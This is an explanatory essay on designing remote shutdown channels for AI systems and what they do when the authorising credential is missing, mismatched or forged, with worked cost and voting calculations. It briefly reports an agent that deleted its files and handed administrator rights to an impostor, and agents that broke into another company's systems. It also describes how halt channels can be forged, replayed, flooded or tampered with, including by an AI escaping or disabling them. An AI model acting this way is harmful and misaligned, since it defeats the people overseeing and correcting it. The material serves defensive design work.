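# Fail-safe defaults for remote shutdown of AI systems: what happens when the authorising credential is missing, wrong or forged

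## What a remote halt channel is and what its default decides

A remote halt channel is the means by which a person or organisation stops an AI system from a distance. The system may be a model, an agent that uses software tools, a cluster of computers or a single chip. The subject has recently become practical. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies arrange to halt dangerous machines, describes how Anthropic withdrew its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all users in June 2026 after a US government directive. It also mentions a July 2026 bill titled the AI Kill Switch Act.

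Suppose a cluster that is training a large model receives an order to stop. The order carries a digital signature, a number that should prove the company's duty officer sent it, but the signature fails the cluster's check. An intruder may have written the order to wreck weeks of work. Or the duty officer may have sent it because the model was doing something dangerous, and the check failed because the company had changed its keys the week before without updating this cluster. The failed check looks the same in both cases, and the cluster must either stop or carry on. The channel's default determines which it does, and whoever built the cluster set that default in advance, deliberately or by neglect.

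### The parts of the channel

Every such channel has six parts:

- The issuer is the party with the right to stop the system, such as its operator, its developer or a regulator.
- The credential is whatever proves the issuer's authority: a signature, a secret key, a licence, an account identity.
- The link carries the credential to the system.
- The verifier is the hardware or software that checks it.
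- The stopping device acts on the result of the check, for example by cutting power or closing an account.
- The final state is the condition in which all this leaves the system.

A weakness in any of them can defeat the rest. The credential can offer almost no protection. In a case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

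The stopping device can operate at the software or hardware level. When a language model is asked to send an email, it only produces text, and a conventional program with access to the email account sends the email. Perez concludes that someone can halt an agent by revoking that program's credentials or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. At the hardware level, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers unplugging only particular chips or servers, or unplugging an entire data centre from its primary and backup power, which would also stop any unrelated computing in the building.

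*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades how ready the relevant technology is to build. It rates data-centre controls, including kill-switches for chips, as "high", meaning they face no technological hurdles. It rates mechanisms inside the chips and software controls as "low", meaning that not even working prototypes exist. These grades are described as preliminary and apply to broad classes of monitoring and restriction, so a high grade for a kill-switch does not establish how the switch should respond to a bad credential.

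"Power off" is often the wrong final state for a halted system. Engineers call the condition it ought to reach the safe state, and getting there can take several steps in the right order. Perez describes how firefighters at Nantes, Quebec, in 2013 put out a fire on a parked freight locomotive and shut down its engine, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been keeping the air brakes pressurised. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic, and forty-seven people died. Shutting down an AI agent can likewise cause harm if the tasks it has scheduled and the instructions it has already sent continue to run without it.

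### Halt orders and operating permissions

In one of the two basic designs for the channel, the system runs until it receives a halt order, a message that tells it to stop. Its default is therefore to keep running, so anyone who wants to prevent a shutdown need only cut the link.

The other way is to require the system to keep renewing a credential that permits it to run. The issuer can then stop the system by declining to renew the credential, without having to get a message through. Because the system stops when no renewal arrives, anyone who wants it down can cut the link. Railways used a version of this long before computers. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, under which a driver whose train set off a small explosive charge on the rail had to stop and then proceed with caution, treating the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

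The best-known form of permission for AI is a licence that the chip itself checks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of independent "security blocks" inside each AI accelerator, the specialised chip that runs large models, to test whether a licence is authentic.

### How a credential proves anything

A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The issuer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. The issuer's computer calculates the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that message. If even one character of the order is changed, the check fails. The verifier does not hold the private key, so an intruder who reads everything stored on the cluster still cannot sign an order.

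A message authentication code does a similar job with a single key that the issuer and verifier share. The issuer calculates a short tag from the message and the key, and the verifier repeats the calculation and compares the two tags. This takes less computing, but a thief who copies the key from the verifier can forge orders that the verifier will accept.

Neither method shows that a message is fresh. In a replay attack, an attacker records a valid message and sends it again to repeat its effect. A genuine halt order from last spring could stop the cluster again today, and last month's licence could keep a chip running after the issuer has refused a new one. The usual remedy is a nonce, a number used once. The verifier picks a random number, sends it out, and accepts only a reply whose signature covers that number, which makes an old recording useless. Petrie gives the security blocks randomly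 generated nonces for this purpose. The method requires a message in each direction, so a verifier that can only receive messages cannot use it.

### What the verifier sees, and what it can get wrong

A credential can be in one of four states. It is valid if the rightful issuer made it for this system and this occasion, and the check succeeds. It is missing if an order arrives with no proof attached, or if a renewal never comes. It is mismatched if it fails the check because the key is out of date, the link garbled the message, or the nonce is old. It is forged if someone without authority produced it or resent it.

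The verifier treats a forged credential as either wrong or valid. A forgery made without the key fails the check, just as an honest mismatch does. A forger can pass the check with a stolen key, or by replaying a recording if the verifier uses no nonces. The default applies only when the check does not succeed, so it does nothing against a forgery that passes.

A missed halt leaves a system running when it should have stopped, and a false halt stops it when it should have kept running. Both errors occur even with the red stop button beside an escalator, which requires no credential. In February 2026, at a station near Boston, riders walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before anyone stopped it, and he died ten days later. A prankster can also press the button, and the sudden stop can injure riders, as Perez points out. Requiring a credential keeps the prankster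 from stopping the machine, but it adds another way to miss a halt, because an authorised person may be unable to prove their authority.

Whenever the credential check does not succeed, the system stops under *halt by default* and keeps running under *run by default*. The table combines the two defaults with the two designs, and assumes that a forger wants the opposite of what the rightful issuer wants.

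| State of the credential | Halt order, halt by default | Halt order, run by default | Operating permission, halt by default | Operating permission, run by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Halts | Halts | Runs | Runs |
| Missing | Halts | Runs | Halts | Runs |
| Mismatched | Halts | Runs | Halts | Runs |
| Forged, fails the check | Halts (false halt) | Runs | Halts | Runs (missed halt) |
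| Forged, passes the check | Halts (false halt) | Halts (false halt) | Runs (missed halt) | Runs (missed halt) |

The rows for missing and mismatched credentials have no verdict because the verdict depends on facts the verifier lacks. For the cluster, running on is a missed halt if the duty officer sent the order, and stopping is a false halt if the intruder sent it. When a system needs a renewable permission to run, a bad renewal need not stop it at once, because it can keep running until its current permission expires.

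The credential has no effect in the two outer columns. A system that obeys every halt order, proven or not, halts in all five rows, so anybody who can reach the link can stop it. A system that runs with or without its permission never halts. If the default has no exceptions, a credential is therefore useful for halt orders only when the system runs by default, and for permissions only when it halts by default. Designers who want a different combination have to soften the default, for instance with a grace period (the time a system may keep running after it can no longer confirm its permission) or with a pause while somebody telephones the supposed sender.

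### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

Requiring the channel to be "fail-safe", as many engineers would, does not settle which default to choose, because the term has different meanings in computer security and safety engineering. The two meanings call for opposite responses to an unproven halt order.

The security meaning of "fail-safe" goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list of principles for protecting information in computers. Their rule of fail-safe defaults is to refuse access unless something explicitly permits it. One of their reasons was that mistakes are easier to notice under this rule. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out a legitimate user, which people soon notice, while an error in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed. Stopping a cluster requires authority, so under this rule the cluster ignores the order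 with the bad signature and keeps running.

In safety engineering, a fault should put the machine into its safe state. Perez describes the automatic shutdown layer of a chemical plant, where sensors, control logic and valves are commonly designed so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards that state. This is the dominant practice in the industry, although the relevant standard does not require it. Under this rule, a halt order that fails its credential check is evidence of a fault in the channel, so the cluster stops.

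Shirey (2007), *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives "fail-safe" two meanings and calls them "opposing design alternatives". In the first, it is a synonym for "fail-secure": a system that fails stays secure, though something may be damaged. In the second, a system that fails prevents damage to data, property and life, though security may suffer. Shirey advised writers to define the word whenever they use it, but this was a personal recommendation, not the position of the internet's standards body. Much current guidance still treats the two meanings as one. For example, arc42's software quality page *Fail-safe defaults* presents software that denies access after an incomplete check and a brake that engages when power fails as the same concept. This does little harm for most systems, but it matters for a halt order, because refusing the order leaves the AI system running.

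Massacci (2019), in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, traces the apparent safety of denying access by default to an unstated assumption that the purpose of a system is to use information. If a program refuses Alice a file, she is no worse off than before. But when software controls physical things, a refusal can leave a person unable to correct a misbehaving machine. Massacci's example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried to override the anti-stall software and, on his reading, the software denied them nine seconds later. The case did not involve a credential, so it shows that refusing control can be dangerous but little about how to check authority. Massacci also acknowledges the opposite risk, that if a pilot on the ground could take over an aircraft by satellite, a terrorist might too.

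Saltzer and Schroeder's point about detection is also reversed when the refused request is a halt order. A verifier that wrongly rejects halt orders shows no symptoms in ordinary use, so its owners may not discover the fault until they need to halt the system. A false halt is hard to overlook. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Perez notes that they found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

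Most of the conflict disappears with operating permissions, where the credential authorises the system to run. Without a verified credential, the security rule prevents the system from running, and so does the safety rule, as long as stopping is safe. Stopping was not safe in Lappeenranta, Finland, where attackers flooded the internet connection of a heating system. The heaters kept rebooting in failed attempts to restore the connection until the heating went off, and by Massacci's account the residents had a freezing week before someone reconnected the system behind a firewall. Where a full stop would itself cause damage, a designer can aim for what Shirey calls "fail-soft", shutting down only the non-essential functions that the failure affects. For an AI agent, that might mean taking away its tools and leaving the rest running.

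### Why "open" and "closed" do not help

Engineers also often use the terms "fail open" and "fail closed". In *Fail Open or Fail Closed?*, a short blog post, Barker gives the standard example of a corporate firewall that hits a fatal error. It can stop filtering and leave the machine open, or reject every data packet. The terms are clear for a firewall because everyone knows what passes through it. Barker then turns to software that regulates the oxygen supply of a deep-sea submersible, where a closed valve would endanger the crew.

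A halt channel contains two gates, one that admits orders to the stopping device and one that admits work to the processors. If the first fails open, the cluster stops, but if the second fails open, the cluster runs. The electrical meaning of "open" adds a third reading, since an open circuit carries no current. Two engineers could therefore agree that a channel must "fail closed" and build machines that behave in opposite ways. "Halt by default" and "run by default" avoid this ambiguity by naming what the system does.

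## Weighing a missed halt against a false one

Whether the cluster with the failed signature should stop depends on how likely the order is to be genuine and how much each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the order is genuine, C_m the cost of a missed halt and C_f the cost of a false one. Running on is a mistake only if the order was genuine, so its expected cost is p × C_m. Stopping is a mistake only if the order was not genuine, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f. Stopping is cheaper on average when p × C_m is larger than (1 − p) × C_f, which rearranges to:

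p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

In an invented example, a false halt costs the company $2m in lost computing time and a missed halt costs $200m. Stopping is the cheaper choice on average when the probability that an unproven order is genuine exceeds 2/202, or about 1%. If one such order in 50 is genuine, continuing to run costs an average of $4m per order and stopping costs $1.96m, so the cluster should stop. If only one in 1,000 is genuine, continuing costs $0.2m and stopping costs almost $2m, so the cluster should keep running.

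The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, derives the same rule in terms of this ratio. If one error is β times as harmful as the other, the threshold is 1/(1 + β). In the cluster example, β is 100.

The cost of a missed halt is usually the hardest number to estimate. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes test questions that omit one of the two costs. The correct answer is to report a probability and decline to decide, because there is no threshold without both costs. A halt channel must either stop the system or leave it running, but its designer can calculate how high the cost of a missed halt must be to justify stopping. If one unproven order in 50 is genuine and a false halt costs $2m, stopping is right whenever a missed halt would cost more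 than $98m. It is often easier to judge whether the cost would exceed $98m than to estimate it exactly.

The rule can also strongly favour not stopping. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) simulated robot arms with monitors that raise an alarm when a task seems to be going wrong, after which the robot stops, resets and tries again. A failing attempt did no damage and ran until its time was up. Stopping it early therefore saved only some running time, while a false alarm meant a reset and a fresh attempt. Even with a monitor that caught every failure immediately, the robots would have done better with no monitor if false alarms interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Similar arithmetic would apply to a halt channel on an AI system whose worst failure is wasted time.

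### How the default changes the odds

The probability p depends partly on the default, although the threshold rule treats it as fixed. Suppose that over a year g genuine orders and h forged ones fail a cluster's credential check, so that p is g/(g + h). Under the rule, halting by default is then the better choice as long as h/g is smaller than C_m/C_f. In the invented example, the company can tolerate just under 100 forged orders for every genuine one.

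If the cluster halts on any badly signed message, forgers who learn this can use a short program to send thousands. If it ignores unproven orders, vandals have little reason to send them, and most of the few that arrive will come from duty officers with outdated keys. So p, the probability that an unproven order is genuine, is high when the cluster runs by default and low when it halts by default. A company that measures p under one default and switches to the other because of the result may find that p has changed. It needs an estimate of p under the default it intends to adopt.

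Public stop buttons have the same problem, although a prankster has to be there in person to press one. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators for fear of pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. A British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. Publicity also encourages people to use the buttons in real emergencies. After a fatal escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, the local transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

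False halts can also cause missed ones. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020), a paper for engineers who design automatic shutdown systems, warns that operators lose trust in a system that often shuts the plant down for no reason, and may bypass it temporarily or permanently. C_f should therefore include some of the cost of later missed halts, as well as the lost production. An attacker who wants an AI system to keep running has a reason to send false halt orders, since enough of them might persuade the operators to disconnect the channel.

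### Voting among several channels

A designer can reduce both errors at once by installing several channels and requiring a set number of them to agree. Ye gives the example of a pipeline with three pressure sensors and two shutdown valves. The system acts when any two sensors report high pressure, and either valve can stop the flow.

Suppose each halt channel misses one genuine order in 100 (miss probability q = 0.01) and signals a halt on two of every 100 occasions when nobody with authority wants one (false-halt probability s = 0.02). The results below assume that the channels fail independently.

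| Channels that must call for a halt | Probability of a missed halt | Probability of a false halt |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel | q = 0.01 | s = 0.02 |
| One of two | q² = 0.0001 | 1 − (1 − s)² = 0.0396 |
| Two of two | 1 − (1 − q)² = 0.0199 | s² = 0.0004 |
| Two of three | 3q² − 2q³ = 0.0003 | 3s² − 2s³ = 0.0012 |

One-of-two voting misses an order only when both channels miss it, but either channel can cause a false halt. With two-of-two voting, a false halt requires a false call from both channels, but either channel can cause a missed order. Ye states the general rule that if a system halts when M of its N channels call for it, M false calls are enough to stop it wrongly, and N − M + 1 silent channels are enough to make it miss an order. For two-of-three voting both numbers are two, so no single faulty channel can cause either error.

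With the invented costs of $2m and $200m, two-of-three voting is the cheapest arrangement in the table if between about one in 2,500 and about two-thirds of the occasions when the channels vote involve a genuine order. Above that range one-of-two voting is cheaper, and below it two-of-two voting is cheaper.

Safety engineers calculate the probability of a missed halt from how often hardware breaks, which gives slightly higher figures than those in the table. If a channel develops hidden faults at a rate λ and technicians test it at intervals of length T, a fault goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the channel's miss probability is about λT/2. The formula is (λT)²/3 for one-of-two voting and (λT)² for two-of-three. A worked example in the trade magazine PTQ (2024) also starts from 0.01 for one channel, and gives 0.00013 for one-of-two and 0.0004 for two-of-three. The figures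 are higher because channels tested at the same time are all most likely to be broken towards the end of the interval.

The engineers' formulas for false halts differ more, since they count false halts per year. In Ye's version, one-of-two voting doubles the rate of a single channel. Two-of-two voting produces a false halt only if the second channel fails before anyone repairs the first, so the rate depends on the repair time. These formulas suit sensors that break at random, but the table's probabilities are a better fit for halt channels that all check the same suspicious message at the same moment.

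### What happens when channels share a key or a network

All of these benefits depend on the channels failing independently. Three verifiers that check signatures against the same public key will all accept a forgery made with the stolen private key, and if the company replaces the key pair without updating them, they will all reject the duty officer's commands. Three channels on one network all stop working when somebody cuts it.

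Engineers account for shared failures with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that affect all the duplicates together. (It is unrelated to the cost ratio β.) The international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 provides formulas for both one-of-two and two-of-three voting, and *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) shows that each has an extra term for shared failures. Duplication does not reduce that term. If 10% of a channel's misses have a shared cause, one-of-two voting misses at least 0.1 × 0.01 of orders, or one in 1,000, rather than the one in 10,000 given in the table.

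Real equipment has proved less independent than designers assumed. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Of 279 dangerous hidden failures in shutdown valves, 68 belonged to events with a shared cause. They proposed beta factors of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook, and concluded that past predictions for duplicated systems may have been too optimistic.

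With the 12% beta factor given for shutdown valves, two-of-three voting in the example would miss about 0.0014 of genuine orders, nearly five times the value in the table, and its false halts would almost triple to 0.0033. It would still be far better than a single channel. But 12% may be too low for halt channels, which, unlike valves, face attackers who look for whatever the channels share. If a thief has the only signing key, the beta factor is effectively 100%. Independent channels need separate keys held by different people, separate networks and preferably separately written software, so that one bug does not disable every verifier.

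The calculation also leaves out the AI system's own behaviour. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that traditional hazard analysis works best when accidents come from broken components, and that systems containing AI can become dangerous while every component works as intended. Voting formulas are still reasonable for the verifiers, cables and relays of a halt channel, which are conventional machinery, unless the AI system can tamper with that machinery and so disable several channels at once.

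### When stopping is itself dangerous

The discussion so far has assumed that a correct halt does no harm. This is roughly true of an escalator, where an abrupt stop may make riders stumble but leaves the machine harmless, but it is not true of a chemical plant. As Perez explains, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and suddenly cutting the power or closing a valve can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators and automatic systems have to shut the plant down in a set order. Machinery standards likewise distinguish between removing power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

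The threshold rule can take account of this. Suppose that, in the invented example, an abrupt stop also wrecks $50m of equipment, whether or not the order was genuine. The expected cost of stopping becomes $50m plus $2m × (1 − p), while the expected cost of running on is still $200m × p. The threshold rises from 1% to about 26%, so an order with a one-in-50 chance of being genuine no longer justifies a halt. If an orderly shutdown reduces the damage to $1m, the threshold falls back to about 1.5%. Making a stop safer therefore lets an operator act on much weaker evidence that the order is genuine.

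The safe response to a stop order sometimes depends on what the machine is doing when the order arrives. On current British trains, pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. This arrangement can also be hazardous. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and climbed out onto the track. A channel that delays a stop for good reasons needs to confirm receipt of the order to the sender.

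The problem is clearer in robots that walk on two legs, because one that stops in mid-stride may fall over. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that estimates, when the stop command arrives, whether the robot can still come to a stand. If it cannot, the controller damps the joints and lets the robot fall. In 179,650 simulated trials, the robot came to a safe stand 96.4% of the time. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, and the limit of recovery was around 2 to 3 metres per second. According to the paper, most current humanoids respond to every emergency stop with the same fixed manoeuvre.

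When an AI system controls equipment, a halt order should start a shutdown sequence suited to the equipment's current state. Cutting power to the computer that runs the model would leave valves, motors or vehicles without a controller. The sequence should run on separate, conventional hardware, because the model's behaviour may be the reason for the halt. Even a successful halt may not restore what the system has already disrupted. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. After the agent is halted, the plants still take days to return to capacity.

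Designers can also require a credential to continue a task but not to take certain safe actions. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots that take instructions from language models, rejects any mission with an invalid signature or an expired authorisation. It allows a small set of emergency actions approved in advance, such as stopping motion, releasing dangerous force or returning to a marked safe position, each under narrow conditions. These conditions matter because releasing force, which is safe when a robot is crushing someone's hand, is unsafe when it is holding a heavy load over that hand.

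### Responses short of a full halt

When the proof behind a shutdown order is weak, the system can do something between halting and ignoring the order. A cluster might run its processors more slowly. An agent might lose the ability to spend money or send messages but still be able to read files.

The case for these responses is that they cost little when the order is false. Suppose that throttling the cluster costs $0.2m if the order is false and prevents 80% of the $200m loss if it is genuine. Throttling then has the lowest expected cost when the probability that the order is genuine is between roughly 0.1% and 4.3%. At a probability of one in 50, halting was justified when the only alternative was to keep running, but throttling is now the better choice, with an expected cost of about $1m compared with $1.96m for halting.

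Several recent designs for controlling agents include such steps. In *Faramesh* (2026), a separate program called a governor must approve each action before the agent's tools carry it out. If the agent loses its connection to the governor, its actions wait or fail, and the loss never counts as permission. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) lets an agent retry a failed step or switch to another method a limited number of times, after which it must escalate the problem, defer the action or stop. Certain checks are also compulsory, so a good overall score cannot make up for failing one. In a halt channel, a limit on retries would prevent a temporary restriction from lasting indefinitely, and a compulsory check would prevent a system's record of good behaviour from outweighing a failed signature.

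An intermediate response can make matters worse. In robot simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, the robot could follow a scripted recovery in which it paused and pulled back its arm before trying to continue. With one control policy, this option raised the number of failed runs that had been recoverable at some point from 14 to 34 out of 66. Under other conditions the manoeuvre reduced the chance of success, so designers need to test a reduced mode as carefully as a full halt.

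Another objection is that confirming a command takes time. Perez describes a hypothetical agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and pausing to telephone the supposed sender would be useless in that case. Confirmation can also take days. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. But restrictions on an agent's tools can take effect quickly if the software checks for them often enough. The system in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) checks its kill switch before every action, so a withdrawn permission blocks the next action without waiting for a credential to expire. The check has to be fast because it runs so often, and the paper adds that operators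 hesitate to use a slow kill switch.

Partial containment may also prevent little of the loss. If throttling prevented only 20% of the loss in the invented example, it would be the best choice only when p lay between about 0.5% and 1.1%, a range too narrow to be much use when p can only be estimated roughly. A slowed system can still do harm, and an agent that has lost one account may be able to act through another. The loss may also grow while the operators are deciding. Barnett and colleagues consider an AI system relatively straightforward to shut down while it is confined to data centres, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers. If there is a real chance of such an escape, C_m rises with every hour of partial measures, and the threshold for a full halt falls.

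## Halt orders that must prove who sent them

A verifier needs more than a valid signature before it acts on a halt order. Suppose the duty officer sends order number 412, which tells cluster 7 to stop all training jobs. The verifier has to check the order's sender, target, integrity, freshness and scope. Then the stopping device has to act, and the cluster has to report back. If the cluster runs by default, it keeps running when any of the five checks fails.

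### From order to confirmed halt

A halt order names the duty officer's key, and the verifier looks for it in the list of keys whose holders may stop the cluster. If the order names no key, the verifier has nothing to look up. If the officer started last week and nobody has updated the list, the verifier rejects a genuine order. An impostor can also name the duty officer's key, so the verifier must check the signature before accepting the order.

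The order also has to name its target. Without a named target, it would work on any cluster that trusts the same key, and an attacker could record an order meant for a test cluster and send it to a busy one. *AuthGuard-R*, the security design for robots, puts the robot's identifier inside the signed message. The robot compares this identifier with one stored on board, because an attacker can rewrite a name that arrives over the network. The same precaution would protect a cluster, but a genuine order would fail if an engineer had renamed the cluster.

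The integrity check catches any change to the order since the officer signed it, but it can also reject an order nobody has tampered with if two programs format it differently, for example by writing its fields in a different sequence. *AuthGuard-R* avoids this by allowing only one way to encode each instruction. It also adds a fixed tag before signing, so that nobody can pass off a signature made for another purpose as approval of a mission.

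A nonce can prove that an order is fresh only if messages travel in both directions, but a counter works over a one-way link. The verifier stores the highest order number it has accepted and rejects any order whose number is not higher. This blocks replays, but it can also block genuine orders from the officer. If the officer's computer fails and a technician restores it from an old backup, it may resume at number 300, and a cluster that has already accepted number 411 will reject its orders until they pass that number. Restoring the cluster's verifier from a backup lowers the stored number, so old orders work again. The replay protection in *AuthGuard-R* has the same weakness, because it works only if nobody can roll back its record of used missions.

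The scope check tests whether the sender is allowed to give this particular order. The duty officer may have authority to stop training jobs but not to cut power to the building. *AuthGuard-R* rejects an action with a missing or ambiguous field instead of inferring what it means. In a halt channel, that rule would reject an order from a hurried officer who wrote only "stop". The designer can prevent this by deciding in advance what a bare "stop" covers.

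Even a valid halt order can fail if a relay sticks or the verifier crashes. *AuthGuard-R* warns that a robot's controller must not carry out the language model's raw commands just because the authorisation software has crashed. A halt channel needs a similar rule for what the stopping device does when the verifier doesn't respond.

The cluster's acknowledgement needs its own signature. It should give the order number and the state the cluster has reached, since a cluster can receive an order without stopping training. Without an acknowledgement, the officer cannot tell whether the order was lost, the verifier rejected it or the reply was lost. A forged acknowledgement is worse, because an attacker who blocks the order and replies "stopped" gives the officer a reason not to resend it. The officer can guard against this by checking something the attacker does not control, such as a separate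 meter on the cluster's power supply.

If the verifier rejects an order, it should report the reason, as *AuthGuard-R* does with codes such as "expired". An officer with an expired key then knows to find another signer, although the same codes can help an attacker improve the next forgery.

Authenticating a halt order helps only if the order arrives. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes renewable permissions for its chips because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, offline chips in unknown places.

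### A kill switch on the chip

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, April 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, builds the checks on sender, integrity and freshness into a circuit on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the AI model. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte trigger. The circuit checks the trigger against a secret key stored on the chip and a replay counter, and disables or slows the processor if it passes. The monitor encrypts the trigger and attaches a message authentication code. This code proves that the sender has the shared key, but doesn't identify the person who sent the trigger.

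The circuit picks up triggers from the path the chip uses to write data to memory. The operating system and the running model cannot detect it there, and it has no software interface that a program could use to bypass it.

Forzani added the circuit to the designs of two GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and tested them in simulation. The circuit authenticated triggers correctly and rejected replays. Each trigger took about 1,376 clock cycles to authenticate, or roughly 1.4 microseconds on a chip running at 1 GHz, and the cryptographic part would occupy less than a millionth of the GPU's area. On these figures, requiring proof adds almost no delay or chip area. But neither design is a commercial AI accelerator, and a simulation cannot show whether someone with physical access to the chip could extract the key or disable the circuit.

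A trigger that fails authentication has no effect, so the chip runs by default. If the monitor loses its key, nobody can use the switch, and the operators need another way to stop the chip, such as cutting its power.

### Why "toggle" is riskier than "set to stopped"

Forzani lists "toggle semantics" among the properties the tests confirmed. In engineering, a toggle usually reverses the current state, so one valid trigger stops the chip and the next restarts it. The alternative is a command that sets the chip to "stopped" no matter how many times it arrives.

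The difference matters when messages get lost. Suppose an officer sends a trigger, gets no acknowledgement and sends another. If the first trigger arrived and only the acknowledgement was lost, a second "set to stopped" changes nothing, but a second toggle restarts the chip. The replay counter does not prevent this, because it would reject an exact copy of the first trigger, but the second is a valid trigger with a new number.

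The table gives the probability that a running chip ends up stopped if each trigger has a 90% chance of arriving and the sender receives no replies.

| Triggers sent | "Set to stopped" | Toggle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 18% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 76% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 30% |

If the officer sends n triggers and each arrives with probability a, the chip ends up stopped with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ under "set to stopped". Under a toggle, it ends up stopped only if an odd number of triggers arrive, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2a)ⁿ)/2. As the officer sends more triggers, the first probability approaches 1 and the second approaches 1/2.

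The same problem would arise if two officers noticed the same emergency and both sent a trigger. An attacker who can delay messages but not forge them could also cause it by holding back the first trigger until the officer sends a second, then delivering both in order. The chip would stop and then restart.

A toggle also lets anyone who can stop the chip restart it. Separate commands for stopping and starting let a designer require more proof for one than for the other.

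### Trains that stop for anyone

A halt order cannot fail for lack of a credential if the channel does not require one. Polish railways use such a channel, an analogue emergency signal called radio-stop that lets staff halt every train nearby. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, quoted in Newswav's *Unidentified assailants use radio signals to halt Polish trains*, explained that a sequence of three tones, sent twice on a particular frequency, opens a valve in the air brakes. Because the tones do not identify the sender, the target or the time, anyone with a suitable radio can copy the signal exactly.

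In August 2023, several people stopped trains in Poland by sending false emergency signals. CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland* reports that a false signal stopped more than 20 trains around Szczecin at about 23:30 on 25 August, and that traffic resumed at around 02:00. That Sunday morning, somebody used the signal near Białystok to stop five passenger trains and a freight train, and police arrested two men, one of them a police officer. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) put the weekend's total at nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed. The following Tuesday, false signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*.

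The motive is unclear. Railway staff reportedly heard the Russian national anthem on their radios, but Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) cites a leading cybersecurity website's view that a prank was most likely. The problem predated that weekend. *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, an account of a Polish audit, mentions disruption from unauthorised radio-stop signals in 2020–2023.

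Sources also disagree about how much harm the false halts did. A transport security specialist quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* pointed out that radio-stop can only brake trains within a few kilometres, and cannot change signals or routes or derail anything. Ireneusz Merchel, president of the network operator PKP PLK, said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that dispatchers and drivers check with each other whether an alarm is real, and that trains move on within minutes if it is not. The stoppage near Szczecin, however, lasted about two and a half hours. But in a later case, Poland's internal security agency, ABW, said in *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* that a man had risked causing a major rail disaster by stopping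 trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year from March 2024.

The operator responded by speeding up the replacement of analogue radios with digital ones. Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi* gives the total cost as about 200 million złoty, most of it for train companies. In January 2025 Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), the Polish infrastructure ministry, told parliament that the operator was replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could handle a signal that is harder to imitate, and would begin studying such a signal that year. The operator had installed digital radio on about 1,600 km of line and had a project under way for about 13,800 km. It can switch off analogue radio-stop only when the digital system is running. The ministry could not give a completion date because the operator and its contractor were still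 in mediation over the schedule.

Requiring proof of who sent an order on a previously open channel is slow to introduce because every receiver has to change. If the new trains ignored the old tones while some staff still had only old radios, those trains would miss real alarms. The digital system can also cause false halts in a new way, by failing. Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026) reports that a failure of Germany's digital train radio stopped trains across the country for about two hours on 23 June 2026.

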